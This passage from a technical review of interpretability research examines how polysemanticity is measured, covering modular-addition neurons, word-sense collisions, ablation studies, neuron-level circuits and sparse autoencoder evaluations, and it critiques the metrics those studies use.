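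The result from Lecomte and colleagues depends on unusual training data in which features never occur together, so two features on the same neuron never cancel out. A commenter on the report predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. The researchers agreed that the assumption matters but replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. They also concede that the penalty on activations is not very common in real networks, but they find in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that noise in the neurons can produce the same effect.

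It is an open question whether researchers can recognise accidental sharing from the trained network alone. The report suggests a remedy that might also work as a test. The researcher duplicates a shared neuron, halves the outgoing weights of both copies, adds a little noise to their incoming weights and trains the network a bit longer. If the sharing was accidental, each copy may end up with one of the two features.

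### A feature missing from the list

In the examples above, the experimenter knows the features. But with the wrong list of features, a neuron that detects only one thing can have a very high count. The clearest cases come from networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic that Gupta and Kumar used to test DPMI. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) shows neurons whose activations rise and fall periodically as either input runs from 0 to 112. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), waves of a single frequency describe most neurons in such a network well.

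McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, give an example for addition modulo 66. The neuron follows the wave

cos(2π · 11a/66)

where a is one of the numbers to be added. The wave repeats every six numbers, with values of 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5. After a ReLU, the neuron responds to 0, 1, 5, 6, 7, 11, 12, 13 and so on, which is 33 of the 66 numbers. Its effective count is about 29. An experimenter who treated every number as a separate concept would call this neuron extremely polysemantic, yet a single property determines all of its responses: the position of a in a cycle of six.

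Capacity has the same problem because it relies on the same list. Suppose a second neuron follows the matching sine wave. Together, the two neurons store one position on a circle, which needs two dimensions anyway. They don't distinguish 5 from 11, because numbers that are six apart have identical directions. But the capacity formula treats each of the 66 numbers as a feature and gives each a capacity of 1/33, which wrongly suggests severe superposition, with 66 features in two dimensions.

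The network needs other frequencies to make that distinction. A wave of frequency 6 gives the number's position in a cycle of 11, and the two positions together uniquely identify each number from 0 to 65. McCracken and colleagues argue that trained networks do something similar with a small set of frequencies, even when these don't divide the modulus.

Fourier analysis reveals the simpler description. It is best applied to the sum that enters the ReLU, because cutting off the negative half of a wave introduces extra frequencies. The neuron in the example responds to one thing if we count frequencies instead of numbers. Evidence also suggests that the waves capture what the network computes. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), researchers extracted the frequencies and phases from the weights of ReLU networks and replaced the weights with ideal waves. This raised the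 accuracy of noisy networks from 0.40% to 95.8%.

Modular addition is a favourable case because Fourier analysis could already describe it. Elhage and colleagues point out that a network that predicts how proteins fold might represent an important chemical structure that nobody understands yet. A neuron that detected this structure would match no existing label, and might respond to examples from dozens of labels that seem unrelated.

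### Words with two senses

In ordinary text, words with several senses, such as "bank", can cause a similar mistake. In an April 2026 study, Ait Hou and Hwa measured how much of the overlap between neurons' responses comes from shared words. They used sentences in which people had labelled the sense of each word, and selected 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different senses. They compared the neurons' activations at the chosen word for four kinds of sentence pair.

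| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "Bank" as a lender, twice | "Bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
| Different word | A word and its synonym | Two unrelated words |

In all nine models tested, which had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, neuron activations were on average more similar for one word in two senses than for two synonyms. If neurons mainly represented meanings, activations should have been more similar for the synonyms. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word in different senses and 0.076 for synonyms.

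Ait Hou and Hwa divide this difference by the difference between the most similar condition (same word, same meaning) and the least similar one (different word, different meaning). The result is above 0 if a shared word adds more to the similarity than a shared meaning does, and 1 if the word accounts for all of it. In GPT-2, the result fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last.

Some of this is unavoidable because GPT-2 reads from left to right. When it reaches "bank" in "The bank was closed", it has no information about which sense is meant. A neuron that responds to both senses at that point may reflect missing context rather than a shortage of neurons. BERT, which also uses the text after the word, reached a lower minimum of 0.21.

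The researchers also studied two SAEs for GPT-2, one with about 32,000 latents and one with about 128,000. They call a latent sense-blind for a word if it is active for both of the word's senses and its average activations for the two differ by less than half a standard deviation. The collision ratio is the share of a word's active latents that are sense-blind.

| Layer | Collision ratio, 32k latents | Collision ratio, 128k latents |
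|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| 8 | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| 11 | 28.9% | 25.9% |

With a dictionary four times as large, the ratio rose slightly in four of the five layers. It should have fallen if latents blended the two senses because there were too few latents. The rise fits the idea that many of these latents detect a word, which is one feature however many senses the word has.

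But the ratio probably also includes latents that have nothing to do with a word's meaning or with the word itself, since these can be about equally active for both senses too. Ait Hou and Hwa's main example is a latent that is sense-blind for 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and active for 47.5% of all inputs. They conclude that it encodes the form of words, but a latent that responds to so many words cannot be detecting any particular one. The measurements are also noisy because there were only about ten sentences per sense. With samples that small, two sets of activations from the same distribution would differ by more than half a standard deviation about a quarter of the time.

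For neurons, the size of the effect depends on how one measures it. Among pairs of inputs that activated neurons flagged as polysemantic, about 57% shared a word. However, this figure applies only to inputs containing one of 407 words that the researchers chose for their ambiguity. When they adjusted a standard polysemanticity score for neurons that reliably detect a word, only 10.4% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2 lost the label, averaged over layers. They describe this as a conservative lower bound, but shared words have not explained the other 90% or so.

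Checking an individual neuron is fairly easy. If the inputs that activate it most contain the same word, the experimenter can try that word in its other sense and then try synonyms. A neuron that responds to both senses but not to the synonyms is detecting the word itself.

### What the count leaves open in a trained network

To calculate capacities in a trained network, the experimenter has to estimate the features and their directions. For the cat and car neuron in InceptionV1, the experimenter could start by estimating the directions for cats and for cars across the whole layer, for example by training linear classifiers on its activations. If the directions were perpendicular, rotation would be a plausible explanation. If they overlapped, the sharing could be superposition or an accident, and deciding between those would require knowing how many features the layer represents, which nobody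 knows for InceptionV1. The estimated directions could also overlap simply because of how the data was collected, for example if the two sets of photographs had similar backgrounds.

Superposition predicts that a combination of neurons can identify a feature that no single neuron does, as the three "social security" neurons do. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a later layer can also recover rotated features from combinations of neurons. The better argument for superposition is that text contains far more n-grams than a layer has neurons, though this assumes that the network represents a large share of them. Chan points out that the world might contain ten million features while a network with a width of 10,000 represents only ten. He still thinks superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity researchers observe, but he wants them to treat it as a hypothesis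 about those observations.

Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claims about a feature. At the lowest level, a layer's activations carry some information about the feature. Higher levels require that a stated kind of decoder can recover the feature accurately, or that researchers have found its actual direction. The highest levels concern the network's behaviour, such as whether changing the feature changes the output through the expected pathway. A response count is evidence only for the lowest level. It shows that a neuron's activation depends on a feature, but later layers might not be able to recover that feature from the activations, or might not use it.

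## Do neurons that respond to few inputs matter more to the network's behaviour?

The number of inputs a neuron responds to depends on its incoming connections, but its effect on the output also depends on its outgoing connections, which the count doesn't measure. Removing a neuron that responds to a single feature could change the output very little if its outgoing weights are close to zero or if another neuron does nearly the same thing. To find out whether a neuron matters, researchers have to intervene on it. They usually do this by ablation, which means holding the neuron's activation at a fixed value, often zero, and measuring how the output changes.

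### Removing neurons from image classifiers

The first large dispute about this, between 2018 and 2020, concerned image classifiers that are now old. Researchers measured selectivity with the class selectivity index, which compares a neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most with its average for the other classes.

Morcos and colleagues ablated neurons one at a time in a small network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They compared each neuron's selectivity with how much the network's test loss rose after its removal. In the digits network, the two were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so removing a more selective neuron tended to raise the loss less. In the ImageNet network, selective neurons were no more important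 than the others.

The negative figure partly reflects differences between layers. Selectivity rises with depth, and ablations in early layers do more damage, so pooling all the layers pushes the correlation below zero. When Morcos and colleagues analysed each layer separately, most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. They also trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the five with the lowest test error withstood ablation better than the five with the highest. They concluded that highly selective neurons might even be harmful, and that studying networks through such neurons could be misleading.

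A test based on total loss is biased against selective neurons. Suppose a ReLU neuron is active for only one of ImageNet's thousand classes. Setting its output to zero changes nothing for the other 999, so removing it can affect at most 0.1% of a balanced test set. Removing a neuron that is active for half of the classes can affect up to 50%. Few real neurons are active for so few classes, but the bias also applies in less extreme cases.

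Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how removing a neuron affected accuracy on each class separately. In a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, removing a neuron that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and by 15% for bedrooms. Overall accuracy is the average over all the classes, so a 23-point fall in one class lowers it by only 23/365, or 0.06 points. Removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%.

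More than half of the neurons in the bed neuron's layer each lowered accuracy by over 10% for at least one class when removed. Looking at the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, since some class will do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random directions, produced by rotating the layer's activations. Removing a random direction did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing a neuron.

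They also confirmed the finding they were replying to. Removing selective neurons reduced overall accuracy less than removing other neurons did, but it reduced accuracy more on the worst-affected class. The two papers agree on the measurements. Whether selective neurons "matter" depends on whether accuracy is measured on the whole test set or on the inputs those neurons respond to.

Removing neurons one at a time also misses the effect of neurons that do the same job. If two neurons both detect beds, the network may work without either one but fail without both. Zhou and colleagues tested groups by repeatedly removing whichever remaining neuron's loss most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five neurons lowered that class's accuracy by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing random neurons made almost no difference. According to *Towards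 falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), another 2018 study, by Amjad and co-authors, found that selectivity looked mildly beneficial when they removed neurons cumulatively, although it had looked useless when they removed them singly.

### Training networks to be more or less selective

Leavitt and Morcos argued in 2020 that ablation cannot settle the question, because it damages a network that learned to rely on the neuron. It does not show whether the network needed selective neurons in the first place. They therefore changed selectivity during training. The training objective became

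loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. With α at zero, training is the same as usual.

The network was a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The third column of the table gives the number of classes a neuron with the average index would respond to if it responded to them equally and ignored the rest.

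| α | Average selectivity index | Equivalent number of classes | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 97 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 128 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | 157 | About the same as at 0 |

Reducing selectivity by more than a third improved accuracy by two points, and accuracy returned to its starting level only when selectivity had fallen by two thirds. For a different network trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about two points. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength they tried, and at α = 5, ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

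The network could have lowered the penalty by rotating its features, so that combinations of neurons remained selective for classes while single neurons did not. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that these also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity hardly changed. In those layers, some of the selectivity may have moved from individual neurons to combinations of them.

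These results show that an image classifier can work well without class-selective neurons, but not that it can work well with polysemantic ones, because a neuron that responds to many classes may still detect a single feature. For example, the penalty favours a neuron that detects fur over one that detects the faces of Siamese cats, although both may be monosemantic. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that they had not measured selectivity for features and that their results might not extend to it.

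Selective neurons may also matter more at some stages of training than at others. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity in early and middle layers rises sharply in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then subsides. Removing class-selective neurons in those layers does much more damage during this period than later. A neuron with a low count in the finished network could therefore be left over from a stage when the network depended on it more.

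### Selective neurons in language models

Ait Hou and Hwa made a similar comparison in language models, using words with two senses. They removed about 50 neurons at a time by holding each at its average activation, and measured the change in the model's predictions by the KL divergence, which is zero if the predictions stay the same. In models with up to 345 million parameters, removing neurons that distinguish the two senses changed the predictions three to five times as much as removing the same number of random neurons or neurons that don't distinguish the senses. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, it changed them only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much.

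The changes were tiny in absolute terms, with divergences between 0.0001 and 0.001. Even the more selective neurons had little effect on the overall output, which is unsurprising for 50 neurons out of several thousand.

As with the bed neuron, removing neurons had a clearer effect on the inputs they respond to. Across 53 words, Ait Hou and Hwa removed GPT-2 neurons selective for one sense of a word and measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. Perplexity rose by 0.55 on sentences that used the word in that sense and fell by 0.10 on sentences that used the other sense. Removing neurons that didn't distinguish the two senses had little effect on either set of sentences. An experimenter therefore needs neurons that respond differently to the two senses to interfere with one and leave the other alone.

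### Using part of a neuron's range

Later neurons may still be able to distinguish the concepts a polysemantic neuron responds to if its level of activation differs between them. For example, suppose one neuron activates at about 2 for business news and about 4 for sports news, while another activates at about 2 for both. At a threshold of 1, both neurons have a response count of two. But a later neuron with a weight of 1 and a bias of −3 could detect sports news from the first neuron and not from the second.

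*Neurons Speak in Ranges* tests whether experimenters can use such differences. The researchers ranked neurons for each concept by average activation size and called the top 30% salient. In GPT-2, the salient neurons for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%, compared with about 30% expected for two random selections of the same size. The researchers count a neuron as polysemantic if it is salient for two concepts. This definition is loose, because a neuron with large activations for all text will be salient for every concept. Positive and negative reviews also share most of their vocabulary.

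They then tried to make the model fail on one concept without affecting the others. The standard method sets the concept's salient neurons to zero for every input. Their alternative sets a neuron to zero only when its activation falls within the range

μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its activations for the target concept. If the activations follow a bell curve, this covers about 99% of them. The table gives the resulting falls in accuracy, in percentage points, for three datasets of labelled text: news stories (AG-News), expressions of emotion (Emotions) and encyclopedia entries (DBPedia-14). The researchers intervened on half of the neurons in one late layer of GPT-2 and on 30% in Llama-3.2-3B.

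| Model and dataset | Target concept, whole neuron | Target concept, range only | Other concepts, whole neuron | Other concepts, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, Emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
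| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Restricting the intervention to a range damaged the target nearly as much as removing whole neurons, and damaged everything else less. It worked well in GPT-2, especially for encyclopedia entries. In Llama it was better than removing whole neurons, but it was still poorly targeted, because accuracy on the other concepts fell by 48 to 66 points. Using ranges also did less damage to Llama's general ability to predict text. Its perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose from 7.0 to 12.8 when the researchers removed the salient neurons for AG-News, but only to 8.0 when they used ranges.

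Overlap between concepts helps explain the remaining damage, because a range wide enough to include nearly all of a neuron's activations for one concept also includes many of its activations for any nearby concept. Suppose a neuron's activations for business news have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the range extends 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean, from 0.75 to 3.25. If its activations for sports news have a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation, only about 7% of them fall within that range. If their mean is 3, about 69% do, even though the two means are still two standard deviations apart.

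In Llama, many concepts have similar activations. The researchers compared every pair of emotions and found that their activations overlapped by more than 75% in about 42% of pairs, and by less than 25% in only 4%. They acknowledge that activation ranges cannot completely separate the concepts in a polysemantic neuron.

This study also uses "neuron" in an unusual sense, to mean an entry in the hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer of the model passes to the next. No activation function acts on these entries separately, so they are less likely to line up with features.

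### Circuits made of neurons

This choice of units matters a lot when researchers try to explain how a model produces a particular output. They often explain it with a circuit, a small set of units that accounts for the behaviour. Many researchers build circuits from SAE latents because they expect circuits built from polysemantic neurons to be large and confusing.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers measured this preference as the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs. They judged each circuit by two numbers, on a scale where 1 is the full model's preference and 0 is the preference that remains when every unit is held at its average.

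- **Faithfulness** is the preference that remains when every unit outside the circuit is held at its average. It should be 1.
- **Completeness** is the preference that remains when the circuit itself is held at its average. It should be 0.

Completeness tests whether units outside the circuit could do the same job. If they could, the network would keep its preference after the circuit was removed.

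To choose the units, Arora and colleagues compared each sentence with a version whose subject was switched between singular and plural, such as "The secretary near the cars". A unit's score is the difference between its activations for the two sentences, multiplied by the rate at which the preference changes with its activation. They added the highest-scoring units to the circuit first. That rate is hard to calculate accurately in a deep network, so they treated the nonlinear parts of the network as constants for each input, a method called RelP. They used this simplification only to choose the units and tested the circuits on the original model.

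A circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, about as good as circuits of the same size made from SAE latents. Two Gemma 2 models showed a similar pattern.

Earlier comparisons favoured latents, partly because they used other units in place of neurons. In each layer, a block called the MLP applies an activation function to thousands of neurons and then combines them into a shorter list of outputs. These comparisons used the outputs as their baseline. Each output mixes many neurons and, like an entry of the hidden state, has no activation function of its own. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made from the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the outputs.

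A small circuit can include polysemantic neurons. Arora and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect, and some of the important ones have mixed responses. The neuron with the highest score at the word just before the verb activates positively on the English pronoun "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns, including the word for "person". Another activates negatively on plural subjects in English and positively on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". Counting words or languages would make both neurons look polysemantic, though grammatical number may connect some of these responses. The sign of each neuron's activation separates its two groups of inputs, much as different activation ranges would.

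The task also makes polysemantic neurons easier to interpret. All the sentences follow four simple templates, so most of a neuron's other meanings never occur. For example, a neuron that responds to both plural nouns and Korean text is unambiguous in an experiment without Korean. The same neurons might be harder to interpret in a circuit for ordinary text, where more of their meanings could occur.

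Arora and colleagues also studied 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, they found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These 23 neurons fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Changing the activations of each group altered the model's top answer in every case but one. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state.

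One neuron in the group for saying a capital had a large effect by itself. By multiplying its activation by factors between 0 and 2, the researchers could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. According to an automatic description, the neuron responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals, which suggests a low response count. But the researchers found it by looking for the neuron with the highest estimated effect in its group. A search for neurons with low counts would also have returned many that hardly affect the answer.

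## How do the counts change when a sparse autoencoder replaces the neurons?

Training an SAE on a layer doesn't change the network, so the cat and car neuron would still respond to cats and cars. The SAE's latents are new units for describing the layer's activations. A claim that an SAE lowers polysemanticity is therefore a comparison between the latents and the layer's neurons. The two sets usually differ in size and in how often their units are active, and both differences can affect the counts.

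### Why sparsity should lower the counts

An SAE has an encoder, which turns a layer's activations v into a list of latent activations z, and a decoder, which turns z into an approximation v̂ of the original activations:

z = ReLU(W₁(v − b))

v̂ = W₂z + b

Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the bias b to minimise

loss = ‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the total activation of the latents, weighted by the constant λ. Some newer SAEs drop the second term and keep only the K most active latents, setting the rest to zero. SAEs with the penalty usually fix the length of their decoder directions, since training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the latents' activations small and the decoder's weights large.

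Suppose a layer has three neurons. A photograph of a cat produces the activations (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a photograph of a car produces (0.8, 0, 0.6), so the first neuron responds to both. An SAE could copy the neurons, with one latent for each. The cat photograph would then activate two latents, at 0.8 and 0.6, and incur a penalty of 1.4λ. The SAE could instead have one latent for the cat direction and another for the car direction. Both directions have length 1, so the cat photograph would activate one latent at strength 1 and incur a penalty of λ. Both versions rebuild the activations perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower penalty, in which each latent responds to one feature.

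However, the penalty applies to each input separately, so it rewards the SAE for using few latents per input, not for giving each latent a single meaning.

The penalty limits how often each latent is active. If an SAE has L latents and an input activates K of them on average, then the average latent is active for a fraction K/L of inputs. For an SAE with 65,536 latents and 93 active at a time, that is about 0.14%. The number of probe inputs that activate each unit must therefore fall, whether or not the remaining inputs have anything in common. Counting the concepts that activate each unit, or measuring how similar its inputs are, gives a more useful comparison.

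In an early study at Anthropic in 2023, Bricken and colleagues had a person rate how interpretable neurons and latents from a small language model were, without knowing which were which. The person found the latents much easier to interpret. A unit with several unrelated meanings is likely to get a low rating, though the rating is not a count.

### Overlap between concepts

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic comparison in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, using five sets of labelled text and two language models. Most of their results concern Gemma-2-2B, a small model for which other researchers had already trained SAEs.

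They use "neurons" to mean entries of the hidden state, as *Neurons Speak in Ranges* does. These entries are less likely than actual neurons to line up with features, so they are an easy baseline to beat. The circuits that Arora and colleagues built show how much the choice of what to count as a neuron can matter.

The simplest measure in the study is overlap. One dataset labels words as nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. For each of these four concepts, Fereidouni and colleagues found the 80 units with the highest average activation. They then divided the number of units in all four sets by the number in at least one. The result was about 38% for the hidden state, about 18% for an SAE with 16,384 latents, and lower still for one with 65,536. This means that all four concepts shared between 36 and 57 of their 80 units in the hidden state, and between 18 and 37 in the smaller SAE.

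Some overlap occurs by chance, and this chance overlap shrinks as width grows, so a wide dictionary would show less overlap than a narrow layer even if nothing else changed. Two random sets of 80 units out of n share 80²/n units on average. For Gemma-2-2B's hidden state, which has 2,304 entries, that is 2.8 shared entries. It is 0.4 latents for a dictionary of 16,384 and 0.1 for one of 65,536.

But the effect is far too small to explain these results. Two sets that share 2.8 units overlap by less than 2%, and the study required a unit to be in all four sets. The number of units expected to meet that requirement by chance is 80⁴/2,304³, or about 0.003.

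Width may still matter in other ways. The top 80 units are 3.5% of the hidden state but only 0.1% of the larger SAE, so the study compares a fairly broad selection with a very narrow one. Ranking units by average activation also lets units with large activations on all text take up places in every set, as in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. Some latents seem to behave this way too. One latent plotted in the paper has activations of roughly 400 to 560 on news stories, while another stays between about 15 and 45.

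An appendix to the paper repeats the analysis with a "top-p" rule instead of a fixed number of units. The rule presumably takes as many units as it needs to reach a share p of the total activation. At p = 0.9, the overlap for parts of speech was 52% for the hidden state, 26% for the smaller SAE and 17% for the larger one. The ordering is the same at every value of p and for every dataset. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on the choice of 80 units, but no appendix gives a chance baseline or compares units at equal width.

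### Separability

Overlap treats a unit as shared even if its activations for two concepts are completely different. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore also measured how well each unit's activations separate the concepts. For each of k concepts, they estimated the distribution f of the unit's activations. They then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence

JSD = H(M) − (1/k) Σ H(fᵢ)

where M is the average of the k distributions and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and log₂ k for distributions that don't overlap. The separability score is √(JSD/log₂ k), which runs from 0 to 1, and the score for a layer is the average over its units.

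Suppose a unit's activation is high for 75% of sports stories and 25% of business stories, and low for the rest. The average of the two distributions is half high and half low, so its entropy is 1 bit. The distribution for each topic has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The divergence is the difference, 0.19 bits, and the score is its square root, 0.43, which indicates a fairly weak separation.

These are the scores for Gemma-2-2B.

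| Units | Active at a time | Parts of speech | AG News | Emotions | DBpedia | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | All | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| 16k latents | 285 | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| 16k latents | 116 | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| 65k latents | 197 | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
| 65k latents | 93 | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |

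Every sparse autoencoder (SAE) scored higher than the hidden state on every dataset. On DBpedia, the score rose from 0.405 to 0.621 with 16k latents and 0.680 with 65k. Sparsity seems to matter at least as much as width, since the wide SAE with 197 active latents scored lower than the narrow one with 116 on three of the five datasets.

A high score doesn't mean a low response count. The neuron imagined earlier, with activations of about 2 for business news and 4 for sports news, would score close to 1. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this and suggest that such a unit may still be considered monosemantic. By the usual definition it is polysemantic, but its two meanings are easy to tell apart by activation level.

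A more serious problem is that the score automatically equals 1 for any unit whose activations all come from one concept. This is reasonable for a latent that activates only for 500 sports stories, but a latent that activates for only one story also gets 1, even if it responded to a comma. A latent that activates for two stories at random would still have a 25% chance of getting 1 if there were four equally common classes. The entries of the hidden state are practically never zero, so they cannot get a score of 1 this way.

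The rule alone could explain the rise on DBpedia only if about 36% of the 16k latents and 46% of the 65k latents were active for just one class, assuming that the others scored the same as the hidden state. The paper doesn't report the real percentages. Because rare latents are a problem, the experiments on removing concepts exclude latents that are active for fewer than 10% of a concept's inputs, according to an appendix. The appendix gives no such limit for the separability score. Recomputing the score with that limit would be an easy way to check how much rare latents affect it.

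Latents with well-separated activations can still mix topics. In an appendix, the 2025 version of *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* examines one entry of the hidden state and two latents that separate the four classes of news story well. For a business story about Microsoft and Dell, all three activated within their usual range for business, but shifted towards their range for science and technology. Five other stories on mixed topics gave similar results. The paper interprets this as polysemanticity, but it could equally be a graded response to one property, such as how technical a story is. Six chosen examples are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

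### Removing a concept

If latents separate concepts better, experimenters should be able to use them to remove one concept while sparing the others. Fereidouni and colleagues tested five ways of doing this. The crudest, full masking, sets every unit with a high average activation for the target concept to zero. Their own method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), reduces each activation x according to how likely it is to come from the target concept i:

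new activation = (1 − π)x, where π = fᵢ(x) / Σₘ fₘ(x)

Suppose there are only two concepts, and an activation of 3 is four times as common for sports stories as for business stories. Then π is 0.8, and removing sports reduces the activation to 0.6. APP does not change activations more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target's mean. AURA, an earlier method, multiplies all of a unit's activations by the same factor, which depends on how well the unit identifies the target. Two other methods, range masking and adaptive dampening, act on activations within the target's usual range.

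Each method's score is the fall in performance on the target concept minus the average fall on the other concepts. Four SAEs, five datasets and two measures of performance (accuracy and confidence) give 40 comparisons with the hidden state. The paper gives the totals for APP, AURA and full masking, and the totals for the other two methods can be calculated from its detailed results.

| Method | Comparisons in which the SAE did better, out of 40 |
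|---|---|
| AURA | 40 |
| APP | 38 |
| Adaptive dampening | 29 |
| Range masking | 22 |
| Full masking | 19 |

With full masking, SAEs did no better than the hidden state. Fereidouni and colleagues conclude that the method is too coarse to exploit the latents' better separation. But full masking may also remove far too much from an SAE. For parts of speech, it masked the top 30% of units. If this means 30% of all latents, it masked nearly 20,000 in the larger SAE, where only about 93 are active at a time. Masking that many could remove almost everything the SAE contributes, which would explain why accuracy fell by the same 67.6 points for the target part of speech and for the others. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the latents are polysemantic.

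APP's success also needs closer examination. The next table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the hidden state and the 65k SAE with 93 active latents.

| Dataset | Target, hidden state | Target, SAE | Other concepts, hidden state | Other concepts, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 27.6 | 58.1 | 5.1 | 27.8 |
| AG News | 35.6 | 62.4 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Emotions | 6.6 | 26.8 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
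| DBpedia | 12.6 | 41.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Named entities | 9.2 | 54.1 | 1.2 | 3.3 |

The SAE did better because APP removed much more of the target concept with it than with the hidden state. APP also damaged the other concepts more with the SAE on four of the five datasets. On AG News, the target lost about 44 times as much accuracy as the other concepts with the hidden state, and about 28 times as much with the SAE. On DBpedia and named entities, this ratio was higher with the SAE. A fairer test would adjust the strength of the intervention until it removed the same amount of the target concept with either set of units, then compare the damage to the other concepts.

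Results were also mixed for the second model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. APP separated the target from the other concepts better with the SAE than with the hidden state on four of the five datasets by accuracy, and on all five by confidence. But using the SAE did much more harm to the model's general ability to predict text. On AG News, for example, perplexity rose by 4.2 with the SAE and by 0.2 with the hidden state.

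Across both models, separability and the success of the partial methods correlated at 0.77. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the hidden states tend to be low on both measures and the SAEs high on both, so much of the correlation may reflect the difference between the two groups.

### An SAE as wide as the layer

Training an SAE with as many latents as the layer has units tests whether width explains the difference. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) did this for CLIP's image encoder in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. The original units were again mostly entries of the hidden state, with 1,024 in most of the layers tested. The SAEs allowed about 20 active latents per image.

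Their monosemanticity score measures how similar a unit's images are, giving more weight to images that activate it strongly:

score = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Here sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images n and m, computed with a separate image model, DINOv2. The sums run over all pairs of different images. The activations a are rescaled so that the unit's lowest activation is 0 and its highest is 1. The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead, which would make scores near 1 almost impossible. This score uses the whole set of images, unlike methods that use only a neuron's top 30 or 50.

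The original units scored 0.0135 on average in every layer. An SAE of the same width raised the average to between 0.03 and 0.17, depending on the layer and the type of SAE, so extra width isn't needed to raise the score. In the last layer, about 90% of the latents scored higher than the original units.

This rules out width as the whole explanation, but rare activation could still have an effect. The original units' scores vary suspiciously little, with a standard deviation of 0.0004 or less. If a thousand units differed in how many meanings they had, their scores should differ too.

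The likely reason is the rescaling. Suppose a set of 50,000 photographs includes 50 of parrots. One unit has a rescaled activation of 1 for parrots and 0 for everything else, so its score is the average similarity between parrots, perhaps 0.8. Another has an activation of 1 for parrots and 0.5 for everything else. It identifies parrots just as well, but pairs of parrots make up only about four millionths of the total weight, so its score is almost the same as the average similarity between any two photographs. An ordinary entry of the hidden state has positive and negative activations, so rescaling probably puts most photographs somewhere in the middle. The figure of 0.0135 would then be a floor for any such unit, not evidence that it has many meanings.

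A simple control would be to keep each original unit's strongest 2% of activations, set the rest to zero and recompute the score. A latent in an SAE of the same width is active for about 2% of images on average, so this would compare units and latents at similar sparsity.

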